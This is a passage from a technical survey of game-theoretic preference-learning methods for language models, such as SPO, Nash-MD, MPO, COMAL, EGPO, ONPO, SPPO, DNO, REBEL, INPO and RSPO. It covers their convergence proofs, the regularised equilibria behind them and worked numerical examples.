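1. Generate a trajectory with the current policy.
2. Compare it with every trajectory in a queue of recent ones, usually 10 to 100, and use its win rate as the reward.
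3. Divide the reward evenly over the time steps.
4. Update the policy with the reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Add the new trajectory to the queue and remove the oldest.

If a trajectory of 1,000 steps wins seven of ten comparisons, its payoff is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and each step gets a reward of 0.0002. Dividing the payoff evenly does not change a trajectory's total reward, so the same policies remain optimal. It does not identify which steps mattered, but Swamy and colleagues found that it sped up training considerably.

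The practical algorithm departs from the theorem in two ways. First, the queue contains trajectories from slightly older policies, so the opponent lags behind the learner. Ailon and colleagues deliberately used a larger lag in their Doubler algorithm, where one side repeats the other side's choices from the previous phase while the other side learns. Second, SPO returns the single policy that does best on validation data, while the theorem covers the average of all policies.

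When the judges are people, it is impractical to have them respond after every trajectory. Developers can freeze the policy, collect a batch of pairs and send them all to the raters at once. The no-regret guarantee still holds if the batches are small compared with √T. The queue works only if all trajectories attempt the same task. A language model answers many different prompts, so developers have to sample at least two responses to each prompt and compare those, as later versions of the method for language models do.

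### Control experiments

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward model on simulated tasks, using programs as judges. Both methods used the same policy optimiser and network sizes. The reward model kept learning from the agent's recent trajectories throughout training, which made it a stronger baseline than the usual frozen one. Freezing it partway through training consistently made its results worse.

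The simplest test had three options and three groups of simulated people, with each group caring about only one pair of options, as in the example from Munos and colleagues. Over 50 million steps, SPO's average choices matched the equilibrium almost exactly for a range of group sizes. Training with a reward model usually produced a policy that always chose the same option. Updating the reward model more often, the possible remedy mentioned earlier, made training unstable.

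Another set of tests used standard simulated control tasks in which the judge always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward. These conditions should favour a reward model, since a hidden score explains every comparison, but SPO still matched or beat the reward model. SPO also used about one million comparisons, while the reward model used 2.5 million, although neither method was tuned to use fewer.

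When each of the judge's verdicts had a fixed probability of being reversed, SPO kept up with the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. Random reversals don't change the equilibrium, because they shrink every margin by the same proportion. If 20% of verdicts are reversed, every margin falls to 60% of its true size. But reversals make the win rate of a single trajectory less reliable. Its standard error can reach 16 percentage points with a queue of ten, and five points even with a queue of 100. A reward model learns from many trajectories together, so much of the noise averages out. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a trained preference model might give SPO the same advantage, but they did not test this.

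In another test, the agent had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its reward in the last quarter of the trajectory below a limit. An agent that earns reward at a constant rate can collect at most four times the limit without breaking the rule. To do better, it has to earn quickly at first and then slow down. SPO consistently exceeded that total, but the reward model often did not. However, the reward model scored each step without any information about earlier steps, so it could not directly represent a rule about the last quarter. A reward model that scored whole trajectories might have done better, since the task doesn't involve a preference cycle.

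The last test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. The judge's preferences depended only on where the robot finished. Each direction lost to those within a 45-degree slice ahead of it, as in a continuous version of rock-paper-scissors. Finishing farther from the centre was also preferred, up to a distance of 10. By symmetry, an equilibrium policy should choose all directions equally often. During training, the robot's finishing points traced a circle of radius 10, and all ten runs showed the same trend. The points covered the circle only when combined across training, because the robot kept switching to the next direction that beat its current one.

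## Making the latest policy converge near a reference model

The guarantee for a single Hedge learner applies to the average of all its policies, but developers normally deploy the latest one, which can be much worse. If the equilibrium policy π* gives every response positive probability, a Hedge self-play step never reduces KL(π* ‖ π_t), the divergence from π* to the current policy π_t.

### Why the latest policy circles

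The proof has three steps:

1. Taking logarithms of the Hedge update gives ln π_{t+1}(y) = ln π_t(y) + η · A(y, π_t) − ln Z_t. Averaging over responses drawn from π* turns this into KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − η · A(π*, π_t) + ln Z_t.
2. Every response that an equilibrium policy uses ties with it. Here π* uses all of them, so A(π*, π_t) = 0 for any π_t.
3. Z_t is the average of exp(η · A(y, π_t)) over responses drawn from π_t. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, which is exp(η · A(π_t, π_t)) = exp(0) = 1. So ln Z_t is at least zero.

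The divergence therefore can't fall. It stays the same only if every response has the same payoff against π_t, in which case π_t is already an equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same cancellation in a lemma about a related algorithm. By Hoeffding's lemma, ln Z_t is at most η²/8, so a smaller step slows the drift but doesn't reverse it.

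In the cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 90%, the first six rounds with η = 1 looked like progress. In fact the divergence from the equilibrium (29%, 57%, 14%) rose from 0.143 to 0.154. With η = 5, the policy completes a lap in about two dozen rounds:

| Round | Policy (1, 2, 3) | KL(π* ‖ π_t) | Strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.14 | Response 3, wins 57% |
| 8 | 7%, 91%, 1% | 0.47 | Response 1, wins 59% |
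| 16 | 78%, 20%, 1% | 0.65 | Response 3, wins 77% |
| 21 | 2%, 12%, 87% | 1.48 | Response 2, wins 67% |

The policy settles on response 2, then moves to response 1, which beats response 2, and then to response 3, which beats response 1. By round 24 it is back at response 2. The average of the first 21 policies is quite good, though, since no opponent beats it more than 52.1% of the time.

The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. If the equilibrium π* leaves some out, A(π*, π_t) is positive while π_t still gives probability to responses that lose to π*, so the policy can move closer to π* as it drops them. If there is a Condorcet winner and the steps are small enough, the latest policy converges to it. When the equilibrium is a mixture, the policy starts to circle among the remaining responses.

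*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem outside preference learning. The latest policies of standard deep reinforcement learning methods converged poorly in Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with a three-card deck.

Deploying the average policy instead requires keeping every past model. A thousand saved copies of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 terabytes. Fictitious play, a classic method in which each new policy is the best reply to the average of all earlier ones, needs the saved copies during training too.

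### Penalising both players

A KL penalty to a reference policy can stop the circling. Munos and colleagues apply it to both players, which gives the regularised game:

A_τ(π, π′) = A(π, π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Each player's distance from the reference policy lowers its own payoff and raises its opponent's by the same amount. Swapping π and π′ flips the sign of the payoff, so the game is still antisymmetric, any policy ties with itself, and one learner is enough. Penalising only one player would break the symmetry, because a policy could then have a negative payoff against itself.

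A player can't influence the opponent's penalty, so against a fixed opponent π it simply maximises its preference rate minus its own penalty. That is an RLHF problem with P(y ≻ π) as the reward, and it has the same closed-form solution. At equilibrium, the best reply to π is π itself, so

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

The RLHF solution is an explicit formula for the policy, but here the policy appears on both sides of the equation, so we have to solve for it. Economists call such a policy a quantal response equilibrium. It chooses better options more often but still chooses worse ones sometimes.

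Existence follows from a version of the minimax theorem for payoffs that are concave in each player's own policy. Munos and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium is unique, and antisymmetry makes the argument short. Suppose π and π′ both solve the equation. Taking logarithms, subtracting one equation from the other, multiplying by π(y) − π′(y) and summing over all responses gives

τ · [KL(π ‖ π′) + KL(π′ ‖ π)] = A(π, π) − A(π, π′) − A(π′, π) + A(π′, π′).

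The outer terms on the right are zero and the middle two cancel. Both divergences must then be zero, so the policies are the same. This also removes the ambiguity that ties between near-identical responses caused in the original equilibrium. Two paraphrases with equal win rates keep the ratio of probabilities they had under π_ref.

The strength of the penalty decides how far the policy can move. Preference rates lie between 0 and 1, so the ratio between two responses' probabilities can change by a factor of at most exp(1/τ), which is 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. For the running example with a uniform reference policy, the regularised equilibria are:

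| τ | Policy (1, 2, 3) | Highest win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 33%, 33%, 33% | 56.7% |
| 1 | 30%, 35%, 35% | 55.1% |
| 0.1 | 20%, 52%, 28% | 53.7% |
| 0.01 | 27%, 58%, 15% | 50.4% |
| Towards 0 | 29%, 57%, 14% | 50% |

The last column shows the drawback of regularisation. The regularised equilibrium is unbeaten only when the penalties are counted, so in the original game an opponent that always answers y can beat it by a margin of up to τ · ln(1/π_ref(y)). With three responses, this bound is small. For a 100-token response with probability e^(−100) under the reference policy, the bound is 100τ, which is too large to guarantee anything even at τ = 0.01.

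Whether the remaining gap is a flaw depends on how far one trusts the judge. Wang and colleagues treat it as a failure to capture people's true preferences. Munos and colleagues use the penalty partly because a developer may want to stay near a policy known to be safe. If the judge is unreliable far from π_ref, beating every opponent according to that judge has little value.

### Nash-MD and online mirror descent

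Nash-MD is the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose for the regularised game. Each round has two parts. It first pulls the current policy towards the reference by taking a geometric mixture,

π_mix(y) proportional to π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ),

which is a weighted average of log-probabilities. For instance, if π_t answers "yes" 90% of the time, π_ref answers it 50% of the time and ητ = 0.25, the mixture answers "yes" 84% of the time, while an ordinary average would give 80%. The algorithm then takes a Hedge step that starts from the mixture and also uses the mixture as the opponent:

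π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_mix)).

The proof that this converges tracks the divergence from the regularised equilibrium π*_τ:

1. Moving to the mixture multiplies the divergence by 1 − ητ or less, apart from an extra term ητ · [KL(π*_τ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_mix ‖ π_ref)].
2. The Hedge step adds at most −η · A(π*_τ, π_mix) + 2η². This uses antisymmetry, since π_mix ties with itself.
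3. The extra term and −η · A(π*_τ, π_mix) add up to −η · A_τ(π*_τ, π_mix), which is never positive because π*_τ is unbeaten in the regularised game.

What remains is KL(π*_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η². The pull towards the reference shrinks the error by a fixed fraction, while the Hedge step adds an amount proportional to η², so smaller steps eventually win. If the step size in round t is 2/(τ(t + 2)), the divergence after T rounds is at most

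8/(τ²(T + 1)).

The bound applies to the latest policy, so there are no old models to store, but the convergence it guarantees is slow. At τ = 0.1, it takes about 80,000 rounds to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01, and win rates could still differ from their equilibrium values by up to seven percentage points.

Online mirror descent extends the Hedge update to other payoffs and penalties. In the regularised game with a KL penalty, it becomes

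π_{t+1}(y) proportional to π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

Mirror descent and Nash-MD both start the step from the mixture π_mix and differ only in the opponent. Mirror descent measures win rates against the current policy π_t, while Nash-MD measures them against π_mix.

Munos and colleagues present this change as the reason for Nash-MD's good behaviour, because the standard theory of mirror descent covers only the average policy. They note that an earlier proof for the latest policy of mirror descent had a speed that depended on the smallest probability in π_ref, which is tiny for a language model. Later work makes the change look less important. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, show that if η is at most τ/(τ² + ½), mirror descent in the regularised game satisfies

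KL(π*_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ/2)^t · KL(π*_τ ‖ π_ref).

This convergence is linear, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. At τ = 0.1, the largest permitted step is about 0.2, and the bound falls a thousandfold in roughly 700 rounds.

### Moving the reference

A regularised equilibrium can be a step towards the equilibrium of the original game. Wang et al. and Liu et al. independently propose solving the regularised game, making its equilibrium the new reference policy, and repeating. Both methods are versions of the conceptual prox-method, which Arkadi Nemirovski described in 2004.

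The reason this works is almost the circling proof in reverse. Let π_old be the reference policy and π_new the equilibrium of the regularised game around it. The equilibrium equation is

π_new(y) = π_old(y) · exp(A(y, π_new)/τ) / Z.

This is a Hedge step of size 1/τ, except that the payoffs are measured against the new policy instead of the old one. Taking logarithms and averaging over π_new, which ties with itself, gives ln Z = −KL(π_new ‖ π_old). The normaliser now has the opposite sign. For any equilibrium π* of the original game whose responses all have some probability under π_old, A(π*, π_new) is at least zero, and so

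KL(π* ‖ π_new) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_old) − KL(π_new ‖ π_old).

For any τ, each stage brings the policy closer to π* until the policy stops changing. In the running example with τ = 0.1, the first stage takes the policy from uniform to (20%, 52%, 28%) and cuts the divergence from 0.143 to 0.061. Near the equilibrium, each further stage cuts the divergence by slightly more than half. A weaker penalty reduces the number of stages needed but makes each regularised game harder to solve.

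Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), the method of Wang and colleagues, solves each stage with magnetic mirror descent, a 2022 algorithm by Samuel Sokota and colleagues. The "magnet" is the reference policy. Each step maximises

A(π, π_t) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t),

so one penalty pulls towards the magnet and another keeps the step short. If η is at most τ/L², where L limits how quickly payoffs can change as the policies do, the divergence from the stage's equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 + ητ per step. Wang and colleagues point out that the step is equivalent to ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game with the slightly smaller step size η/(1 + ητ). The novelty for language models is therefore mainly the moving magnet. Since it is hard to tell during training whether a stage has reached its equilibrium, they move the magnet after a set number of steps.

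COMAL, short for Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm, doesn't specify how to solve each stage. Liu and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game if some equilibrium gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the starting policy. Each stage needs only an approximate solution, as long as it makes sufficient progress. They don't give a convergence rate for when the reference moves. With a fixed reference and a penalty proportional to the target accuracy ε, they show that about 1/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to get within ε of the equilibrium.

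The toy test uses three responses that beat each other in a cycle, with majorities of 90%, 90% and 80%. Repeated DPO, repeated training with a related loss called IPO, and SPPO all circled away from the equilibrium. INPO, a self-play method with a fixed reference, converged to the wrong point, so its gap from the equilibrium stayed constant. Only COMAL reached the equilibrium.

Once the reference moves, however, nothing keeps the policy close to the original model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy could drift too far and lose quality, and they address this concern with the convergence theorem and experiments. But the theorem only guarantees convergence to an equilibrium of the judge's preferences. If the penalty was meant to guard against the judge's mistakes on unfamiliar responses, moving the reference removes that protection.

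### Extragradient and optimistic steps

Measuring payoffs against the new policy stops training from circling the equilibrium, but the new policy isn't known before the step. Solving a whole regularised game is one way to find it, although guessing it takes less computation.

Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO) takes a trial step to get the guess. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, adapt it from a 2021 algorithm for games with an entropy penalty:

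1. Take a mirror descent step in the regularised game, so that π_trial(y) is proportional to π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).
2. Return to the starting point and repeat the step against the trial policy, so that π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_trial)).

With exact win rates, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium after T rounds is at most (1 − ητ)^T times its starting value. Reaching accuracy ε in the original game takes about 1/ε rounds, up to logarithmic factors, when training starts from a uniform reference policy and τ is set in proportion to ε/ln(n), where n is the number of responses. The reference policy does not need to be updated during training.

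The step size can be at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. This limit is about 0.14 for three responses, but effectively zero for all the responses a language model could give. Each update also uses two rounds of comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues are unusual in analysing noisy win rates. If the noise in each estimate has scale σ, the convergence rate stays the same, but the error bound levels off at 4σ² · ln(3n)/τ instead of zero. With three responses and τ = 0.1, lowering that limit to 0.01 would take about 2,200 comparisons per win rate in every round. Weakening the penalty to τ = 0.01 would raise this to about 22,000.

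In their simulations with exact win rates, EGPO's error fell in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the theorem predicts. Its lead over other methods was largest at τ = 0.01. With stronger penalties, plain mirror descent did about as well, which fits the later proof by Liu and colleagues. Nash-MD, run with a fixed step size, levelled off at a higher error, as its theory also predicts.

Optimistic Hedge saves the extra comparisons by using the last payoffs as the guess. *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020) derives the rule for general min-max problems. In the preference game, it can be written as

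π_{t+1}(y) proportional to π_t(y) · exp(η · [2 · A(y, π_t) − A(y, π_{t−1})]).

In the running example with η = 1 and no KL penalty, an ordinary Hedge step near the equilibrium increases the divergence by about 1.1% per round, while an extragradient step reduces it by 1.1% and an optimistic step by 1.2%.

Optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO) applies this update to language models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* that the exploitability of the average policy falls like 1/T, compared with 1/√T for plain mirror descent. Their bound, converted to exploitability, is 2√D/T, where D is the largest divergence of any policy from the starting one. The square root can't be right for large response sets. Suppose one response always beats e^100 others that tie among themselves. From a uniform start with their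 step size of ½, the winning response takes about 400 rounds to become common. After 300 rounds, the bound on exploitability is below 7%, but the true figure is almost 50%. A bound proportional to ln(n)/T, like the one for Optimistic Hedge in the previous section, is consistent with this example.

Zhang and colleagues deploy the latest policy but warn that it may not converge because their game has no KL terms. Chen and colleagues have since proved that if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability and η is below 1, the latest policy of this update eventually approaches an equilibrium of the original game at a linear rate. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) extend linear convergence to optimistic and extragradient versions of a large family of updates, in games where any number of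 players have purely cyclic incentives.

For language models, an equilibrium that gives every possible response some probability is implausible, because maximal lotteries rarely use more than a handful of candidates. Even when one exists, the proven bound on the waiting time before fast convergence begins grows at least like 1/ε⁶, where ε is now the smallest equilibrium probability. That factor is about 118,000 for the three-response example. With n possible responses, it is at least n⁶, because ε can't exceed 1/n. Chen and colleagues believe that their bounds are loose, but they also cite a 2024 result that optimistic updates of this kind can be arbitrarily slow in some games with only two options per player.

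Chen and colleagues compared the algorithms on random games with 10 responses, and on games with 100 responses in which a neural network represented the policy. Optimistic Hedge converged to the original equilibrium at a linear rate in the small games and beat the other methods in the large ones. Methods with a fixed penalty of τ = 0.001 levelled off at an error set by τ. SPPO, MPO and ONPO failed to converge. Each update in these three methods requires solving an inner optimisation problem, and the experiments allowed ten gradient steps for it, which may have been too few. The failure is therefore evidence of a problem with the implementation more than with the theory. They lacked the resources to test their own proposal on a language model.

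| Method | Update | Guarantee for exact updates | Main assumptions | Toy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Hedge step from the mixture, against the mixture | Latest policy within 8/(τ²(T + 1)) of the regularised equilibrium | Step size shrinks over time | With fixed steps, stopped short of the equilibrium |
| MPO | Mirror descent with a pull towards a magnet that moves between stages | Linear within each stage; stages converge to the original equilibrium | Magnet starts with every response possible; η ≤ τ/L² | Did not converge with ten inner gradient steps |
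| COMAL | Any solver for each stage, then move the reference | Latest policy converges to the original equilibrium | Some equilibrium uses exactly the starting policy's responses | Only method of five to solve a three-response cycle |
| EGPO | Trial step, then the real step against the trial policy | Latest policy: (1 − ητ)^T to the regularised equilibrium, about 1/ε rounds to the original | η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1) | Linear convergence, with the largest lead at τ = 0.01 |
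| ONPO | Latest payoff counted twice | Average policy: order 1/T; latest policy: linear in the end | For the latest policy, some equilibrium uses every response | Did not converge with ten inner gradient steps |

All these analyses let the algorithm adjust each response's probability separately, whereas a language model's parameters affect many responses at once. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that simple self-play converges for policies with shared parameters if the KL penalty is strong enough. Adding a second penalty, which keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself, removes that condition. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that most convergence analyses also treat the preference game as fixed and known, while in practice the learner has to discover it from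 comparisons.

### How cyclic preferences set the speed

If a single set of scores nearly explains the preferences, finding the equilibrium should be easy, because the problem is close to ordinary RLHF. Koriyama and Liang (2026) make this precise in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. They approximate the payoff A(y, y′) by a difference of scores, f(y) − f(y′), choose f to minimize the largest error, and call that minimum C. C is zero if the scores match every payoff exactly. Otherwise it lies between one third of the largest loop total |A(x, y) + A(y, z) + A(z, x)| and the full total. In the running example, the loop total is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7 and C is 0.7/3, or about 0.23.

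Their mirror descent algorithm alternates two updates. The opponent plays its full best reply to the current policy in the regularised game. The learner then takes a step against that opponent, with penalties for moving away from the reference policy and from its own current policy. If the step size η is at most τ/C², the divergence of the latest policy from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ per round. Magnetic mirror descent has a similar guarantee, but here the permitted step depends on the preferences only through the part that scores can't explain. With τ = 0.1 and the largest permitted step, the divergence in the example falls by at least 16% per round. Replacing C with the largest payoff, 0.4, would guarantee a fall of only 6%.

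When C is smaller than τ, the players don't need a penalty for leaving the current policy. They can exchange full best replies, and each reply divides the distance from the equilibrium by at least τ/C. The first best reply to the reference policy is the RLHF solution with P(y ≻ π_ref) as the reward. Koriyama and Liang show that when C/τ is small, the second reply already captures the main effect of the cycles. In the example at τ = 1, the first reply is (30.1%, 34.4%, 35.5%) and the second is (30.0%, 34.8%, 35.2%), while the equilibrium is (30.1%, 34.8%, 35.2%). At τ = 0.1, the replies overshoot and never converge.

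Choosing the step size for the fast rate requires an estimate of C, which is hard to compute for a large set of responses. Sampling is also difficult, because the learner's update involves a geometric mixture of two policies, as in Nash-MD. Mixing their distributions one token at a time only approximates the mixture over whole responses. Koriyama and Liang suspect, but don't prove, that fast convergence for strongly cyclic preferences always needs the extra penalty that creates this mixture.

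## Turning the game update into language-model losses

A language model can't carry out the Hedge update exactly, because the normaliser Z_t, which makes the new probabilities sum to one, is a sum over every possible response, and each payoff A(y, π_t) is an average over every possible opposing response.

Most practical methods start by taking logarithms of the update:

ln[π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)] = η · A(y, π_t) − ln Z_t.

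The left side is the log-ratio between the new policy and the old one. It is easy to compute for any response, because both policies assign a probability to each token. The right side can therefore serve as a target. Developers sample responses from the current policy, estimate their payoffs and train the model until its log-ratios are close to the targets. If the log-ratios matched the targets for every possible response, the training would reproduce the Hedge update exactly.

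Let ℓ(y) = ln[π(y) / π_t(y)] be the log-ratio of the policy π during training. Each round starts with π = π_t, so ℓ(y) is zero for every response. Suppose the policy has produced four responses to a prompt and the judge has compared every pair:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| **2** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
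| **3** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| **4** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

The average includes each response's tie with itself, and the payoff is the average minus ½.

### SPPO: one target per response

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, fit each response separately. Their method has the same full name as SPO, the algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, so they abbreviate it to SPPO. The loss for a response is

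[ℓ(y) − η · A(y, π_t)]²,

with the payoff estimated from the sample. At η = 2, the target for response 1 is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, so training should multiply its probability by e^0.4, or 1.49. The target for response 4 is −0.30, which means multiplying its probability by 0.74.

This loss has no normaliser because Wu and colleagues replace it with a constant. They write the update with P instead of A, so their constant for ln Z_t is η/2, which corresponds to zero here. They justify this by assuming that the preference probability for each pair of responses is either 0 or 1, with equal chance. Every response then wins about half its comparisons against a large sample, so Z_t is about 1. But when a policy ties with all its own responses, the update leaves it unchanged, so the constant is exact only when no update is needed.

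This hardly matters for small steps, because ln Z_t lies between zero and η²/8. If the four responses above were the only ones, each with probability 25%, SPPO's target probabilities at η = 2 would add up to 103.9%. The exact update would multiply the probability of response 1 by 1.44, compared with 1.49 for SPPO's target.

However, Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000 in their experiments. The target for response 1 is then 200, which means multiplying its probability by e^200. A response whose probability starts above e^(−200) can't reach that target. Training stops far short of the target anyway, because each round makes one pass over about 20,000 prompts with a low learning rate.

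At the start of a round, when ℓ(y) is zero, the gradient of the loss is −2η · A(y, π_t) · ∇ln π(y). A gradient descent step therefore raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its payoff. This is a policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning, with the win rate as the reward, as in SPO. Wu and colleagues point out this connection and call SPPO "semi-online" because it samples responses once per round instead of at every step. As long as the log-ratios stay far below targets such as 200, the learning rate and the amount of training limit how far the policy moves in a round, and the KL penalty in the derivation has little effect.

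### DNO and REBEL: differences between two responses

The normaliser is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another removes it:

ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) = η · [A(y, π_t) − A(y′, π_t)].

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) introduced DNO, which fits this difference with the cross-entropy loss that reward models use. The target is q = σ(A(y, π_t) − A(y′, π_t)), the model's prediction is q̂ = σ([ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′)]/η), and the loss is

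−q · ln q̂ − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q̂).

For responses 1 and 4, the payoffs differ by 0.35, so the target is σ(0.35), or 59%. The prediction starts at 50% and reaches the target when ℓ(1) − ℓ(4) = 0.35η. At η = 2 the difference is 0.70, so the ratio of response 1's probability to response 4's about doubles. SPPO's targets imply the same change, since 1.49/0.74 is also about 2.

REBEL, from Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, uses a squared error instead:

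([ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′)]/η − [r(y) − r(y′)])².

The reward r can be any score. For the preference game, it is the win rate against the current policy, so the target for responses 1 and 4 is 0.35. Gao and colleagues designed REBEL as a simpler alternative to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind much early RLHF. PPO needs four large models in memory (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic that predicts rewards), but REBEL has no critic.

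Gao and colleagues also analyse what happens when the fit is imperfect. For a fixed reward, let ε be the average squared error on the kind of pairs used for training. After T rounds, at least one of the policies falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most a constant times (√(1/T) + √(C · ε)), where C is the largest factor by which the comparison policy makes a response more likely than the training data does. If the data almost never contain the responses that a better policy would give, C is very large, and the bound is weak even when the error on the training pairs is small.

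When data are limited, fitting only differences leaves each probability undetermined. A model can double the ratio between responses 1 and 4 by raising the probability of response 1 and lowering that of response 4. It can also halve the probability of response 1 and quarter that of response 4, with the freed probability going to texts that nobody has judged. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that DPO often lowers the probability of the losing response while barely changing that of the winner, and they present SPPO's separate targets as the remedy. If a model fit the differences for all pairs of responses, its probabilities would be fully determined because they must sum to one.

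### INPO: one verdict per pair

SPPO and DNO need to estimate how often a response beats the current policy, which takes several comparisons per response. Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, needs only one verdict on each pair. It takes mirror descent steps in the regularised game, so its log-ratios start from the geometric mixture π_mix of the current and reference policies:

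h(y, y′) = ln[π(y) / π_mix(y)] − ln[π(y′) / π_mix(y′)].

The exact step makes h(y, y′) equal to η · [A(y, π_t) − A(y′, π_t)]. INPO samples two responses from π_t, asks the judge which is better and minimises

[h(winner, loser) − η/2]².

The target is η/2 for every pair, whatever the win rates. Yet the loss has the same minimum as one that uses the true win rates:

1. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of h. Averaged over the judge's possible verdicts, the loss is therefore P(y ≻ y′) · (h − η/2)² + P(y′ ≻ y) · (h + η/2)². Multiplying out gives [h − η · A(y, y′)]² plus a constant, so a single verdict stands in for the margin between the two responses.
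2. Let g(y) = ln[π(y) / π_mix(y)], so that h(y, y′) = g(y) − g(y′). The only term that involves the judge is −2η · A(y, y′) · [g(y) − g(y′)]. By antisymmetry, its average over pairs from π_t is −4η times the average of g(y) · A(y, π_t).
3. With the difference in win rates as the target, the corresponding term is −2η · [A(y, π_t) − A(y′, π_t)] · [g(y) − g(y′)]. It has the same average, because A(π_t, π_t) = 0.

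In the cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 90%, comparisons of responses 2 and 3 under a uniform policy push response 2 above response 3, since 70% prefer it. The first round of Hedge instead raises response 3 above response 2. INPO's loss matches Hedge once all three pairs are combined, because the scores that best fit the three margins in squared error are −0.100, +0.033 and +0.067 for responses 1, 2 and 3, exactly their payoffs in that round.

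The proof works only if both responses are independent samples from the current policy. If developers keep just the best and worst of a larger sample, as Wu and colleagues do, the pairs have a different distribution and the averages in steps 2 and 3 change. Each verdict is also noisy, so a good fit requires many pairs.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, when each step is exact, INPO's latest policy approaches the regularised equilibrium at a rate of 1/T. This bound is at least four times as large as Nash-MD's, but INPO is easier to run because it samples from the current policy rather than a geometric mixture.

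*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) gives another interpretation of SPPO and INPO, in which the policy learns in each round to imitate an expert policy defined by the judge's preferences.

### RSPO: a choice of penalty

SPPO has no penalty for leaving the original model. Each round starts from the last round's policy, so the model can keep drifting towards responses on which the judge is unreliable. RSPO, from Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, adds one term to the SPPO loss:

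[ℓ(y) − η · A(y, π_t)]² + λ · R(π, π_ref).

R measures the distance from the reference policy, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Applying the same penalty to both players keeps the game antisymmetric for any choice of R, so one learner is still enough.

The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is large when the policy gives responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is large when the policy stops giving responses that the reference policy often gives. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, a stronger forward KL penalty made responses shorter, while the reverse KL penalty raised the win rate measured without length adjustment. Combining the two worked best for one of their models.

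Tang and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with penalty R, assuming exact updates, a small enough step, and an R that curves at least as strongly as the term that keeps each step short. When that term is a KL divergence, a forward KL penalty can fail the curvature condition once the policy gives two or more responses higher probability than the reference policy does. The guarantee is therefore more secure for reverse KL than for the other penalties RSPO allows.

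### Online IPO and the self-play gradient

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) began as a method for stored comparisons. It looks for the policy with the best win rate against a fixed opponent, minus a KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) changes only the source of the data, by sampling both responses from the policy in training. With m(y) = ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)], the loss is

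[m(winner) − m(loser) − 1/(2τ)]².

Each gradient step treats the sampled responses as fixed data. There are no separate rounds, because the opponent changes whenever the policy does.

The gradient of this loss points in the same direction as self-play in the regularised game:

1. As with INPO, averaging over verdicts turns the loss for a pair into [m(y) − m(y′) − A(y, y′)/τ]² plus a constant.
2. Its gradient is 2 · [m(y) − m(y′) − A(y, y′)/τ] · [∇ln π(y) − ∇ln π(y′)]. Swapping y and y′ flips the sign of both brackets, so the two responses contribute equally on average, and it is enough to follow y.
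3. Averaging over y′ turns A(y, y′) into A(y, π) and m(y′) into KL(π ‖ π_ref). The latter is the same for every y, and such constants drop out because ∇ln π(y) averages to zero under π.

Up to a constant factor, gradient descent therefore moves the policy in the direction

average of [A(y, π) − τ · m(y)] · ∇ln π(y).

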